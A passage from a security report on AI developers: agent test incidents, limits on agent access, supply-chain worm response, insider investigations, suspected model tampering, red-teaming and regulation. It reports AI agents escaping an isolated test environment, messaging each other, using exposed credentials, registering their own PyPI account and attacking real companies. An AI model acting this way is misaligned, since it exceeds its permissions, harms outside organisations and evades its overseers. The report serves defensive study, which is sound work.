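Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports no evidence of tampering with public models or datasets, and says the company's published packages were clean. The company later said the only customer content accessed was five datasets that seemed to be connected to the tests (quoted in Schneier, *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, 2026). The agents had also found 14 exposed Hugging Face credentials that gave permission to change files. If they had used these to alter popular models, the harm could have spread to everyone who downloaded those models.

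OpenAI missed several chances to stop the agents earlier. In late May, one of its teams noticed agents leaving each other messages. A monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, but on-call staff decided the evaluation could continue, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). OpenAI also had a system for monitoring models' written reasoning but wasn't using it on these tests. OpenAI estimates that the system's current version would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach.

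### Misconfigured tests at a contractor

Mythos 5 was working in a test environment built by Irregular, a company that several AI developers pay to test their models. Irregular had left internet access on by mistake. Models from Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI compromised outside organisations during Irregular's tests, according to Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026). In one of Anthropic's cases, the fictional target shared its name with a real company's website, and the model attacked the real company. Willison (2026) quotes a statement from OpenAI describing the same kind of mix-up.

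Irregular blamed "human oversight" and said it normally checks that its targets aren't real companies, according to CyberScoop's *Irregular says 'human oversight' responsible for AI sandbox escape incidents*. The Record reports that Irregular did not say how many incidents there were in total. Anthropic accepts part of the blame, since either company could have checked every route to the internet beforehand or watched the logs during the tests. The two affected organisations that Anthropic had reached by the end of July hadn't noticed the intrusions.

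A developer that hires an outside tester should ask for four things in the contract:

1. Before each series of tests, someone tries to reach the internet from inside the environment and confirms that it fails.
2. Someone checks every invented company, website and package name against real ones.
3. The instructions state which systems the model may attack and let it stop if the task looks impossible.
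4. Someone with authority to end the test watches it while it runs.

Irregular argues that some tests need internet access to be realistic, because real attackers have it. For those tests, the tester can open only the connections that each one needs. AISI no longer allows internet access by default, and its staff must now justify it for each evaluation.

These precautions would have done less in the other two cases, because AISI had chosen to allow internet access and OpenAI's agents broke out of an environment that was meant to be isolated.

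### Limits on access and what they cost

Agents doing ordinary office work are less likely to behave like this. All three tests asked models to attack something, with the usual safeguards switched off. OpenAI found that adding the instructions and software that surround the public ChatGPT could reduce its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure in the same test more than a hundredfold. OpenAI measured this itself, and even a low rate matters when thousands of copies are working. Limits on access also reduce the harm from prompt injection and mistakes, whatever the model's tendencies.

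| Measure | What the company does | Cost in usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| A separate identity | Gives each agent its own account and labels each run in the logs | More accounts to manage, and the agent can't open a file just because its user can |
| Narrow, expiring credentials | Issues a token for one task, which stops working when the task ends | Long tasks may fail halfway, and the agent can't follow a problem into another system |
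| Human approval to publish | Lets the agent prepare packages, code changes and messages, but not release them | Finished work waits for a person, especially overnight |
| Approved add-ons only | Offers fixed versions from an internal catalogue | Staff wait for new tools and never get some of them |
| A named responsible person | Makes one employee answerable for each agent and able to stop it | One person can supervise only a few busy agents, and false alarms interrupt useful work |

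If an agent works through an employee's account, an investigator may be unable to tell which of them did something. *AI Agents Have Become an Insider-Risk Problem* (Schuett, 2026) recommends least privilege and clear attribution for this reason. Giving the agent a separate account also lets the company revoke its access without locking out the employee. Each copy of the agent needs its own label too, because otherwise many copies will look like one user.

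Limiting a token's permissions does little good if the agent can get credentials with broader access. OpenAI's agents used credentials that other people had exposed on the internet. An agent should therefore run on a machine with no saved passwords and connect only to approved addresses. Very short-lived tokens are awkward for long tasks. The runs in Anthropic's incidents involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work, and a one-hour token would expire many times during a legitimate task of that length. A separate system can renew the token automatically, as long as the task is still open and nobody has raised an alarm.

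Restrictions on an agent's right to publish also have to cover accounts it creates for itself. Mythos 5 registered its own account on PyPI, so removing its permissions on a company account would have made no difference. The network has to block uploads to public registries and new registrations on outside services.

Human approval works only if people have time for it. If a company's agents propose 200 changes a day and each takes five minutes to review carefully, the reviews take nearly 17 hours. Staff with that workload will soon approve changes without reading them. It makes more sense to require approval for actions that affect outsiders or can't be undone, and let agents work freely on drafts and test copies. As with software releases, the approver should see the change itself and confirm it with a hardware key.

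Whoever approves an add-on has to read its instructions and tool descriptions as well as its code, and read them again for each update. Coding assistants should also ignore configuration files that come with someone else's project until a person has accepted them. This is a nuisance for engineers who open many unfamiliar projects, so they may prefer to open them on a disposable machine.

The person responsible for an agent needs a clear rule for handling doubtful alerts, since OpenAI's staff let a test continue in June after seeing one. OpenAI now expects its responders to pause the activity behind any alert of the highest severity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. When the responsible person changes jobs, the agent's access should end unless a named successor takes responsibility for the agent.

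Few companies have published how much such limits slow their work. OpenAI (2026) said in July that it had imposed strict controls "at the cost of research velocity", and in August it reported significant delays to its research, without giving figures. A company can reduce such delays by applying the strictest limits only to agents that both read outside material and hold valuable access. An agent that works on a copy of harmless data, with no credentials and no network connection, can have much more freedom.

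## Responding to a compromise

Even strict limits on people, packages and agents sometimes fail, and the company then has to act before it knows what happened. The right first steps differ for a compromised package or account, a suspected insider, and a model that somebody may have altered.

### A compromised package or account

If malware from a package has run on company machines, the safest order of work is usually this:

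1. The security team tells every engineer what has happened, and asks them not to revoke tokens, delete files or open the affected project.
2. It pauses software releases and searches all machines centrally for signs of the malware.
3. It cuts affected machines off from the network but leaves them switched on, because switching off erases evidence in memory.
4. It copies the memory, the malware and the logs to storage that the affected accounts can't reach.
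5. It removes the malware.
6. From a clean machine, it revokes every credential the affected machines could reach, including tokens already issued, and then creates new ones.
7. It rebuilds the affected machines and looks for anything an attacker did with the old credentials.
8. Someone tries the old credentials to confirm that they fail.

If an attacker took over an account without running anything on a company machine, the team can revoke that account's access immediately.

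Responders who check only the people who installed a compromised package will miss some of the affected machines. CISA's *Supply Chain Compromises Impact Nx Console and GitHub Repositories* (2026) describes a malicious code editor extension that reached machines through automatic updates. One of those machines belonged to a GitHub employee, and the attackers used it to copy GitHub's internal repositories. In August 2026 a worm spread through keyv and related packages, which store temporary data for other programs. Marinho (2026), in *Don't Revoke That Token Yet*, found that the worm also planted commands that ran when someone opened a copy of the project in certain coding tools. An engineer or AI agent could infect a machine just by opening the project to investigate.

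### Why deleting the package is not enough

By the time a company deletes a malicious package, the malware has probably sent off the credentials it found, and it may have installed other programs that remain. Marinho advises rebuilding any machine where the malware definitely ran, since a published list of malicious files may be incomplete.

Removing a malicious package can trigger its malware. The malicious versions of Microsoft's agent-framework ran whenever Python started, and pip, the usual tool for removing Python packages, is itself a Python program. Help Net Security reports that the security firm StepSecurity therefore advised isolating affected machines before running Python or pip.

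Replacing a stored password or key stops an attacker from using it again, but doesn't cancel tokens that a service has already issued. AWS's *Disabling permissions for temporary security credentials* gives their lifetime as 15 minutes to 36 hours, with a default of 12 hours. If malware obtains a 12-hour token at 9 a.m. and the company replaces the stored key at 10, the attacker can still use the token until 9 p.m.

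AWS checks a token's permissions at every request, so an administrator can disable a stolen token within minutes by removing those permissions. AWS's *Revoke IAM role temporary security credentials* describes another method, a rule that refuses all tokens issued before a chosen time. Legitimate users then have to request new ones. The rule doesn't affect permanent keys or stop an attacker who can still request new tokens, so the company also has to disable any compromised keys and block the attacker from requesting tokens.

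### Isolating machines before revoking credentials

Mini Shai-Hulud, the worm that spread through TanStack's packages in May 2026, made it dangerous to revoke stolen credentials immediately. It left a program on the victim's computer that checked every 60 seconds whether the stolen GitHub token still worked. If GitHub rejected the token, the program deleted the user's home directory. Immediate revocation had been the usual advice in 2025, and Cullen recommended it in a notice for CERT/CC, an American centre that coordinates reports of software flaws.

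The August worm had a similar trap, but the attackers could change the command remotely, so defenders could not know in advance what revocation would trigger. Mishcon de Reya reports that the malware in Tensorlake's package in October could also wipe files after a revocation.

Disconnecting an infected machine from the network doesn't trigger the malware's trap because, as Marinho explains, the program waits for GitHub to reject the token, and a disconnected machine receives no answer. Isolation also stops the malware from sending out more data. Removing the malware before revoking the token protects the machine if someone reconnects it too early. Responders need to copy the evidence promptly because the August program deleted itself after about 24 hours.

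Some official advice doesn't specify the order of response steps. CERT.UG's *"Mini Shai-Hulud" Supply Chain Worm Compromises TanStack, Mistral AI*, from Uganda's national cyber emergency team, mentions that the worm can wipe systems but tells victims to replace all credentials immediately.

Infinum's *When Revoking a Token Wipes a Machine* describes how a software company handled the May attack. The company messaged all its engineers before changing any credentials, then scanned every device through its management software. It planned to isolate any infected machines and copy their disks before replacing secrets, but found no infections.

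Delaying the revocation of a stolen token is risky because an attacker can keep using it elsewhere after the infected laptop is isolated. Pausing releases reduces the danger but leaves the token valid. If the token could still expose model weights or let someone publish software, and the team can't quickly find the infected machine, it should revoke the token even if doing so might cause the machine to be wiped. The company can restore the machine from a backup, but it can't undo the theft of model weights.

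### OpenAI's two certificate changes

OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026) says that the worm reached two employees' devices and took a limited amount of credential material from code repositories those employees could open. OpenAI isolated the affected systems and accounts, ended user sessions, replaced all credentials in the repositories, restricted code releases and hired an outside forensics firm. It reported no evidence that anyone had misused the credentials, altered its software or reached customer data.

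The repositories contained signing certificates, which computers use to check that an app comes from OpenAI. Someone with a stolen certificate could make malware look like ChatGPT. OpenAI replaced the certificates and told Mac users to update their apps by 12 June, when it planned to revoke the old Mac certificate. Users of its Windows and iOS apps didn't have to do anything.

Revoking the Mac certificate immediately could have blocked new downloads and first launches of genuine apps. OpenAI instead arranged for Apple to stop notarising apps signed with it. Notarisation is Apple's check on an app, and Macs block apps without it by default. A fake app signed with the certificate could then run only if the user deliberately bypassed the warning. OpenAI said it would revoke the certificate sooner if it saw misuse.

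OpenAI had done almost the same thing a month earlier. According to its report *Our response to the Axios developer tool compromise* (2026), the automated job that signed its Mac apps ran a malicious version of axios on 31 March. OpenAI thought the malware had probably not taken the signing certificate, because of when each step of the job ran, but treated it as stolen. On 10 April it announced that it would revoke the certificate on 8 May. The worm struck three days after the revocation date, so Mac users had two compulsory updates within five weeks.

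OpenAI traced the axios incident to a misconfigured job that used a movable version label and had no waiting period for new packages. It then sped up work on a waiting period, checks on where packages came from, and better protection for credentials in its build systems. But it was introducing these controls in phases, and the two employee devices hit by the worm didn't yet have the settings that would have blocked the infected package. A phased introduction is reasonable, since a faulty setting could stop everyone's work, but it should start with people who can access signing certificates or weights, as these two employees apparently could. Keeping certificates in a separate signing service, out of code repositories, would also have reduced what the worm could take.

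### One missed credential at Grafana Labs

The same worm infected build machines at Grafana Labs, which makes software for monitoring computer systems. Staff replaced the credentials they thought it had exposed, but missed one. Grafana Labs' *Post-incident review for TanStack npm supply chain ransom incident* (2026) records that an attacker used the missed credential 60 hours after the first infection, copied all the company's repositories and demanded a ransom, which the company refused to pay.

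This time Grafana Labs suspended every application connected to its GitHub account, including those with no sign of compromise. It froze non-critical code changes for just over eight days. Staff reopened each repository only after reviewing it fully and moving it to short-lived credentials. This approach is disruptive, but it also disables credentials that responders have overlooked.

Replacing credentials one at a time lets an attacker who still has a valid token copy the new credentials. In the case of Trivy, a scanner, this window lasted a few days, according to Mondoo's *CVE 2026 33634*. Step 8 would have revealed that LiteLLM's master key had not been revoked.

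Grafana Labs says nobody altered its codebase, but its timeline lists malicious changes that staff reversed. The security firm Mandiant found no evidence of tampering in Grafana's public projects or in the repositories behind its products, so those changes may have been elsewhere.

### A suspected insider

Responders need to warn the whole engineering team about malware, but a general warning about a suspected insider would give that person time to delete evidence and would damage their reputation if they are innocent.

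Investigators should first preserve records. They copy the relevant logs to storage the suspected insider can't reach, stop automatic deletion, and note who handles each copy. Specialists should work on a copy of a laptop's disk and leave the original untouched, so that a court can rely on it. Investigators should also keep evidence that might clear the person, such as a manager's request for the files.

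Only the people who must act on a suspected insider compromise should know about it. They might be one investigator, a lawyer, someone from human resources and one executive. The group needs a channel the suspect can't read, which may rule out company email if the suspect is an administrator. If the suspect works in security, an outside firm should investigate.

The company should involve the lawyer before anyone reads private messages, searches a personal device or questions the person, because privacy and employment laws limit all three. If there may have been a crime, the company should also ask the police how to handle physical evidence, such as the recorder that prosecutors say a former OpenAI engineer hid in a meeting room, before moving it. Police may want the company to let the person carry on as normal while they gather evidence. The company can agree for a short time if the person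 can't reach weights or release anything, but otherwise the risk is too high.

All of a person's access should end at the same time, normally at the start of the meeting where the company notifies them. This includes accounts, open sessions, building passes, remote connections and any AI agents working on their behalf. Disabling only the login may not be enough, since AWS says a signed-in user's temporary credentials can last up to 12 hours. AWS's *Use a Deny policy to revoke active user permissions* recommends preparing a blocking rule in advance, so that an administrator only has to add the person's name.

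The logs may point to the wrong person. In October 2026, the LiteLLM attacker used three engineers' accounts, which could have looked like three colleagues working together to someone who had only the logs. Help Net Security reports that the attacker also deleted records, which limited the evidence investigators had. Before accusing anyone, investigators should check whether someone else could have used that person's account.

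Putting a suspected employee on paid leave, with a neutral explanation to colleagues, does less damage than suspending them publicly. The employee should hear the specific concern and have a chance to answer it, with a lawyer if they want one. If the investigation clears them, the company should restore their access and tell everyone who knew about the suspicion that it was unfounded.

### A model that may have been altered

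The team first stops further training and any new releases, and keeps a copy of the suspect model as evidence. It then lists every product that uses the model, every model adapted from it, and any training data the model generated, because tampering can spread through all three. Until the team knows more, the model shouldn't have tools or credentials.

The company can restore an earlier version, retrain from verified data, or keep using the suspect model under restrictions. In an invented example, it finds poisoned training examples 30 days after it last verified a copy of the model. It trained the model throughout those 30 days on 2,000 chips, at $2 per chip for each hour:

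Cost of repeating the training: 2,000 × 24 × 30 × $2 = $2.88 million

Checking the data would take ten days. Ten reviewers, at $800 a day each, could check the restricted model's work.

| Choice | Time | Cost | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restore the verified copy | 1 day | Little computing, but a month of improvements lost | Tampering may have begun before the copy |
| Retrain from that copy on verified data | 40 days | $2.88 million, plus the data checks | The same, and the checks may miss poisoned examples |
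| Continue under restrictions | None | $8,000 a day, plus the uses given up | The tampering remains, and reviewers may not recognise it |

How much doubt remains about the restored copy depends on when the tampering began. Suppose the person who could have planted the examples had access for 120 days, the edit logs are missing, and tampering was equally likely to begin on any of those days. The chance that it began before the verified copy is:

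90 ÷ 120 = 75%

That assumes the verification, like a hash, could not detect poisoning. If it included tests that would have caught half of such cases, the chance would fall only to 60% (0.375 ÷ 0.625). The company could remove this doubt only by going back to a copy from before the person had access. Repeating 120 days of training would cost about $11.5 million.

In this example it makes sense to restore the verified copy immediately, keep it under restrictions as well, and check the data while deciding whether to retrain. The verified copy is older and may lack recent safety fixes, so it needs testing before it returns to service. Retraining from a point before the person had access is easier to justify for a model that will write code for release or help to train its successor. Removing all the training data the person could have changed is safer than searching for individual poisoned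 examples. Comparing the suspect model with the restored one may reveal what the tampering was meant to do.

There seems to be no well-known public case of a developer restoring trust in a large model after tampering. ByteDance said its intern's interference hadn't affected its commercial models, and xAI only had to change Grok's instructions. Grafana Labs' recovery is a useful comparison, but its staff could read code changes one by one, including 2,300 in a single critical repository, and nobody can review a model's weights that way.

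### Whom to tell, and when

Customers need to hear as soon as there is something they should do, even if the investigation has barely started. OpenAI published its notice about the TanStack attack after two days and its notice about the axios attack after ten. Both notices gave Mac users a deadline and listed the versions that would stop working. The TanStack notice also warned against installing apps from links in emails, which is sensible because criminals can imitate a security notice. An early notice should separate what the company has confirmed from what it suspects, since LiteLLM had to correct parts of its first account. If a model may have been altered, customers need the hashes and dates of the affected versions so they can check their copies and anything they adapted from them.

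A company that finds malware in a package should tell both the maintainers and the registry within minutes. The registry can block the release, but the maintainers have to find out how the attacker got in, or another malicious version may follow, as happened with agent-framework. The report should go to an address or phone number the attacker is unlikely to control. In the axios case, that ruled out the maintainer's own account.

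Other AI developers may be facing the same attacker. They can search their own systems if they receive the malware's hashes, the addresses it contacted and a description of the attack method. Sharing these doesn't require revealing customer data or research. Marinho built a free scanner for the August worm from lists that three security companies had published. Competitors may hesitate to share such details during an emergency, so it helps to agree in advance on named contacts and what they may share.

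A company should report extortion, theft or a suspected insider to the police early, while records still exist. A national cyber agency such as CISA can warn other organisations without naming the victim. The company's lawyers also need to know on the first day, because some legal reporting deadlines start when the company learns of a breach, not when it finishes investigating.

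## Judging whether the protection is adequate

Board members, customers, auditors and regulators mostly learn about a company's security from documents the company wrote. To judge whether the protection would work, they need evidence the company could not produce just by writing well.

### Policies, records and attack tests

A written policy shows an outsider what the company intends. Records from the company's systems, such as a current list of who can copy the model weights, show that staff are following the policy. Only an attack test shows whether the protection stops someone who is trying to get past it.

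Earlier cases show how each kind of evidence can mislead. xAI had a review process for Grok's prompt, but someone bypassed it. LiteLLM's records listed a leaked key as marked for revocation, but the key still worked. KnowBe4 ran a background check and four interviews and still hired an impostor.

A test covers only a few methods on a few days. It makes sense to require one for whatever protects weights, signing keys and release systems, and to accept records for the rest. Delaney and colleagues add that if a company is breached despite measures that looked adequate on paper, readers should have less confidence in its other paper assurances. They also want companies to give the strongest arguments against their own conclusions and to explain any evidence they leave out, because otherwise a reader can't tell a deliberate omission from an oversight.

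### Questions to ask

The answers below are invented.

| Subject | Question | Weak answer | Strong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | Could a caller get a new login device from your help desk? | "Support staff take a course every year." | "Testers made 40 calls in May and two worked. We changed the procedure, and 40 more calls in July failed." |
| People | Which accounts can still log in without a passkey? | "We have rolled out passkeys." | "Eleven out of 3,000, none with access to weights. Here is today's list." |
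| Insiders | How many people can copy the weights? | "Only those who need to." | "23, down from 60 in January. Nine of them used that access last month." |
| Insiders | Would you notice if one of them did? | "We have monitoring software." | "A tester copied a dummy file in March. We noticed after six hours, which was too slow, and we test again next month." |
| Insiders | Can the chief executive change a released model alone? | "She would never do that." | "No. She tried it in front of the auditor, and the system refused." |
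| Suppliers | How fast could you find every copy of a malicious package? | "Our vendors are certified." | "We rehearsed it with a harmless package. It took 50 minutes, and we missed two laptops." |
| Suppliers | What can your labelling firm read or change? | "The contract requires confidentiality." | "Only its current tasks. In a drill, we cut off its access in four minutes." |

Several of the strong answers admit a failure. A company that reports only successes may have set itself easy tests.

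An auditor should choose which records to examine. To check that accounts close when people leave, for example, the auditor can take names from the payroll and look up each account. If 10% of leavers still have a working account, a random sample of ten has about a 65% chance of including one (1 − 0.9^10), and a sample of thirty about 96%. In MeriTalk's *Trump's AI Accord Draws Calls for Stronger Agency Resilience*, Bill Wright of the data storage company Everpure similarly says auditors need the underlying data and records.

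A low number of staff flagged as possible insider threats can mean that a company has few such threats or that its monitoring is poor. Delaney and colleagues count a low number as evidence of safety, provided the company vets people thoroughly. It is stronger evidence if the monitoring also flagged a tester posing as a thief.

### Tests by hired attackers

A red team is a group that attacks an organisation with its permission. A test of the routes in this report usually runs like this:

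1. The company and the testers agree in writing on the target, the permitted methods and the systems that are out of bounds.
2. A few people at the company know about the test, and one of them can stop it at any hour.
3. The testers go after a harmless stand-in, such as a marked dummy file as large as the real weights, and record everything they do.
4. Afterwards they compare their record with the company's alerts, to separate attacks that staff noticed from those that failed by luck.
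5. The company fixes the weaknesses, and the testers try again.

In a staged deception, a tester might call the help desk posing as an employee who has lost a phone, or approach a researcher posing as a recruiter. In a planted-insider test, the tester starts with ordinary access and tries to copy a dummy file or get a harmless, marked change past reviewers. The company can give the tester a new researcher's account or, at greater cost, have the tester apply for a job under a false identity, which also tests its hiring checks.

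Suppliers are harder to test because a company can't give permission to attack someone else's systems. The company can ask a supplier to agree to a joint test, or place a harmless package in the company's own package mirror and see which controls respond. It should not test volunteer maintainers, who haven't consented, because pressuring one as an exercise would do the same kind of harm that Lasse Collin suffered as the maintainer of XZ Utils.

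Experts consulted by Gekker and colleagues ranked specifications for the most demanding red-team tests second among all priorities for cost-effectiveness, and protocols for auditing AI companies seventh for importance. Irregular, which employs three of the authors, sells both red-team testing and audits, so RAND asked its reviewers to look for bias. Given the incidents in Irregular's own test environments, a client should check a tester's safeguards as well as its skill.

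### Ethical limits on deceiving staff

Real attackers exploit fear, loneliness and debt, but testers should not send false news about illness, dismissal or immigration status, approach an employee's family, or use romance, blackmail or real bribes. Personal accounts and homes should be out of bounds. A lawyer should review the plan, since laws on recording and impersonation vary. Managers should get results by team, without names, so that staff still report real mistakes.

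Planting a tester as an insider also deceives colleagues, who may come to like and help the tester. A shorter test does less damage, and the company should tell those colleagues afterwards what happened and why.

These limits leave coercion and long friendships largely untested, although capable intelligence services use both. A company can partly address this by having an employee volunteer to play someone who has given in to blackmail, so that testers can see how much the employee could take with their access. This measures the damage a coerced employee could do, but not how likely anyone is to give in.

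### What thirty failed attacks prove

Suppose testers make 30 independent attempts and none succeeds. If each attempt has a true chance *p* of succeeding, the probability of seeing no successes is (1 − *p*)^30. The highest *p* that still gives this result at least 5% of the time is the upper limit at 95% confidence:

(1 − *p*)^30 = 0.05

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/30) ≈ 9.5%

If none of 30 attempts succeeds, dividing 3 by the number of attempts gives a quick approximation of the 95% upper confidence limit on the attacker's success rate, in this case 10%. The defence could therefore still fail almost one time in ten, and an attacker who made 20 attempts against such a defence would have about an 86% chance of getting in. The testers would need 299 attempts without a success to bring the upper limit down to 1%. If one of the 30 attempts had succeeded, the limit would be about 15%.

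The calculation assumes the attempts are independent. If three support workers each took ten of the calls, and each always reacts the same way, the calls amount to only three independent attempts. The share of support workers who would give in could then be as high as 63% (1 − 0.05^(1/3)). Staff who recognise the first call may also warn the others, which is good security but makes the later calls easier to resist.

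The limit also applies only to the methods the testers used. Thirty failed phone calls are no evidence of how staff would respond to a false recruiter, and a test from last year may be a poor guide to the risk from cloned voices today. If no attempt succeeded, the report should therefore give the number of attempts, how many different people they reached, and what the testers were not allowed to try.

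### What three developers promise

The safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind set out what each company intends to do as its models become more dangerous. Because they are policies, they are the weakest of the three kinds of evidence, but they show which attackers each company is trying to stop.

Anthropic is the most explicit about the limits of its protection. It has said its ASL-3 standard doesn't cover sophisticated insiders. The 2025 version of its policy also excluded state programmes that target the company specifically, including by compromising an insider. Delaney and colleagues report that Anthropic does test its defences against models that act as insiders, by training models to misbehave deliberately and checking whether its monitoring catches them.

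OpenAI's April 2025 framework requires safeguards to be robust against malicious actors, "either internal or external", and against misaligned models. Its controls include supply-chain security and outside audits. Unlike Anthropic's framework, it doesn't list the attackers it excludes, so a customer would have to ask OpenAI how capable an insider it expects to stop.

Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework, which refers to RAND's security levels, recommends roughly SL2 for models that could give serious help with weapons of mass destruction or cyberattacks, and higher levels for models that could speed up or automate AI research. RAND's scale places insiders in the category above the one SL2 is meant to stop. A model with dangerous weapons knowledge could therefore meet the recommendation and still be exposed to a disgruntled employee. The framework's expectations of suppliers also come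 mainly from RAND's levels.

### What the rules require

The European Union's code of practice is voluntary, but signing it gives a developer a recognised way to show that it complies with the EU's AI Act. The American state laws apply to large developers of the most advanced models. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) describes the White House accord as a one-page statement that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed on 29 September 2026.

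| Rule | Insiders and suppliers | Who checks | What happens on failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | Protection against insiders, including models that steal weights or commit sabotage; background checks for employees and contractors who could reach unreleased weights | The European AI Office | Fines under the AI Act of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
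| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | A published framework that covers protecting unreleased weights from insiders and outsiders, and risks from internal use | The state's emergency office receives reports; the Attorney General enforces | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act, in force from January 2027 | Nearly the same as California | An office in the state's financial regulator; the Attorney General enforces | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for later violations |
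| Illinois's SB 315, in force from January 2027 | The same model, plus a yearly independent audit from 2028 | Outside auditors and the state's emergency agency; the Attorney General enforces | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for later violations |
| White House accord | No specific commitment on either | An internal team, an outside auditor and a committee of the board | No legal penalty |

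The dates for the Illinois law come from Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), and the penalties come from Carahsoft's *Illinois SB 315 Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* notes that private citizens can't sue under the law.

The bill text published by the Illinois General Assembly requires a framework to cover "unauthorized modification or transfer" of unreleased weights, so it addresses alteration as well as theft. The clause doesn't mention algorithmic insights. None of the five rules sets detailed requirements for software packages, data vendors or hosting companies, even though most of the compromises recorded in this report came through suppliers.

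The state laws let a developer decide most of what its framework promises, then hold the developer to those promises. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* notes that neither California nor New York requires an independent audit. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* describes the Illinois audits as compliance audits. An auditor who only checks whether a company followed its own framework may have to pass a company whose framework promises very little.

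SB 53 and the EU code set different rules for reporting stolen weights. SB 53 counts the theft as a critical safety incident only if it leads to death or injury. If a foreign government obtained the weights and no one was hurt, the developer might not have to report the theft under that law. The EU code asks developers to report serious security breaches, including theft of weights, within five days.

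*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the White House accord as voluntary, and Trump called it "morally binding". Its commitments, quoted at length in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, concern whether models behave as intended. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord sets no single testing method and no common government-appointed auditor. Each company can therefore choose an auditor and a standard that suit it. The accord does have those auditors report directly to a board committee, which could help when executives override controls, provided the committee is independent of those executives.

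### Public disclosure or secrecy

Delaney and colleagues would put details of insider defences in a confidential annex for regulators, so that thieves can't read them. Companies rarely publish the results of attacks they hire testers to carry out, for the same reason. Illinois exempts some of the information it collects from public-records requests.

Secrecy also protects a company from embarrassment, and outsiders can't tell which purpose it serves. The same argument applies to governments. In September 2026 a coalition asked the White House to publish its voluntary framework for reviewing advanced models, arguing that such a framework must be public and developed openly (Americans for Responsible Innovation, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). Delaney and colleagues concede that confidential reporting works only if the regulator has the staff to understand what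 it receives.

A company can avoid much of the conflict by separating results from methods. It can publish which attackers it doesn't try to stop, who tested it, how many attempts they made and whether it fixed what they found. Alarm thresholds, names and the details of unfixed weaknesses can stay in the annex. Anthropic's admission about sophisticated insiders was useful to customers, and foreign intelligence services probably learned little from it that they hadn't already assumed.

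### Fixed or flexible standards

Supporters of fixed standards want every company to meet the same minimum, so that customers can compare companies and a careless developer can't write itself an easy framework. For example, a rule that everyone with access to model weights must use a hardware key is simple to check.

Fixed rules can go out of date quickly. A rule written in 2025 might well have required companies to revoke stolen tokens immediately. Doing so in May 2026 would have set off the Mini Shai-Hulud worm's trap. A rule that accepted any package with a valid provenance record would have let the worm in. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call their framework "conditional rather than prescriptive", since the right protection depends on the insight being protected and who is likely to steal it.

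A reasonable compromise is to fix a short list of basic measures and the tests a company must pass, and let the company choose how to pass them. A regulator could, for instance, require a company to stop a planted insider with an ordinary account from copying a dummy model, and to repeat the test every year. Someone would still have to decide how hard the tests should be. Under the accord, the companies will meet to agree on standards, and they have an interest in tests they can pass.

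### Government vetting and open research

Governments can search intelligence files that employers can't. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) told defence, energy and intelligence officials to form partnerships with willing AI companies within 120 days. The partnerships may include help with vetting staff, shared threat intelligence and joint red-team exercises. The memorandum doesn't require any company to take part, and it doesn't create a clearance for AI staff.

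Supporters of stricter vetting point to recent cases. Amy Kremer, who chairs the advocacy group Humans First, argues in Mint's *AI national security threat* that a spy needn't steal a model, because just learning what a company is working on and with whom is valuable. The article cites the OpenAI engineer accused of making recordings and the thefts from Google, but prosecutors have not charged the engineer with espionage, and a judge overturned Linwei Ding's espionage convictions in the Google case.

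Some politicians think vetting is too weak. In January, eleven US senators urged the Energy Secretary to ban Chinese citizens from the national laboratories, according to The Tribune's *US senators urge ban on Chinese citizens at national labs*. About 3,200 Chinese nationals had received clearance to work there in the 2024 fiscal year. The senators argued that Chinese law obliges citizens to help the country's intelligence services, and that the department couldn't properly check so many people. The same reasoning would apply to AI companies.

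Such a ban would seriously disrupt AI companies. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* cites an estimate that about 70% of leading AI researchers based in the United States in 2023 were born or educated abroad. In June 2026 the Commerce Department required a licence before any foreign person could use two of Anthropic's models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic couldn't screen users by nationality, so it suspended both models worldwide and cut off its own foreign employees' access to them. The department lifted the controls on 30 June, after two weeks of negotiation.

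Opponents of broad restrictions also cite the first Trump administration's China Initiative. It charged dozens of ethnic Chinese scientists and then dropped nearly all the charges, according to C4ISRNET's *After watchdog slams understaffing, AI to vet Pentagon-backed professors' China ties* (2026). The Quincy Institute argues that excluding people by nationality would push talent elsewhere and speed up China's own research. It favours open fundamental research, with tighter controls in a few clearly defined areas.

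Just Security proposes vetting employees according to their level of access. Most would need only a check of their immigration status and of government watch lists. Those who query unreleased models or test them for weapons knowledge would also answer questions about travel, business ties and continuing contacts abroad. The few who could move raw weights or switch off a model's safeguards would face the strictest checks, modelled on those for government clearances.

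In California, an employer that buys a background investigation from an outside firm generally has to tell the candidate what it covers, get written consent and offer a copy. Critics say these rules prevent checks for foreign influence, because a counterintelligence assessment shouldn't go to the person it concerns. Just Security suggests that the government keep the sensitive information and send the company only a recommendation. That would protect the government's sources, but an employee could lose a job over a mistake without ever seeing it. Such a scheme needs an independent reviewer who can see the evidence and hear the employee's answer.

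Full clearances would also be slow. Homeland Security News Wire's *Security Clearances Don't Determine Whom a President Can Trust* cites a government finding that the fastest 90% of initial Top Secret clearances took an average of 206 days in early 2025, against a goal of 114. A researcher who waited that long could miss most of a model's development. The delay is a strong practical reason to require clearances for very few people.
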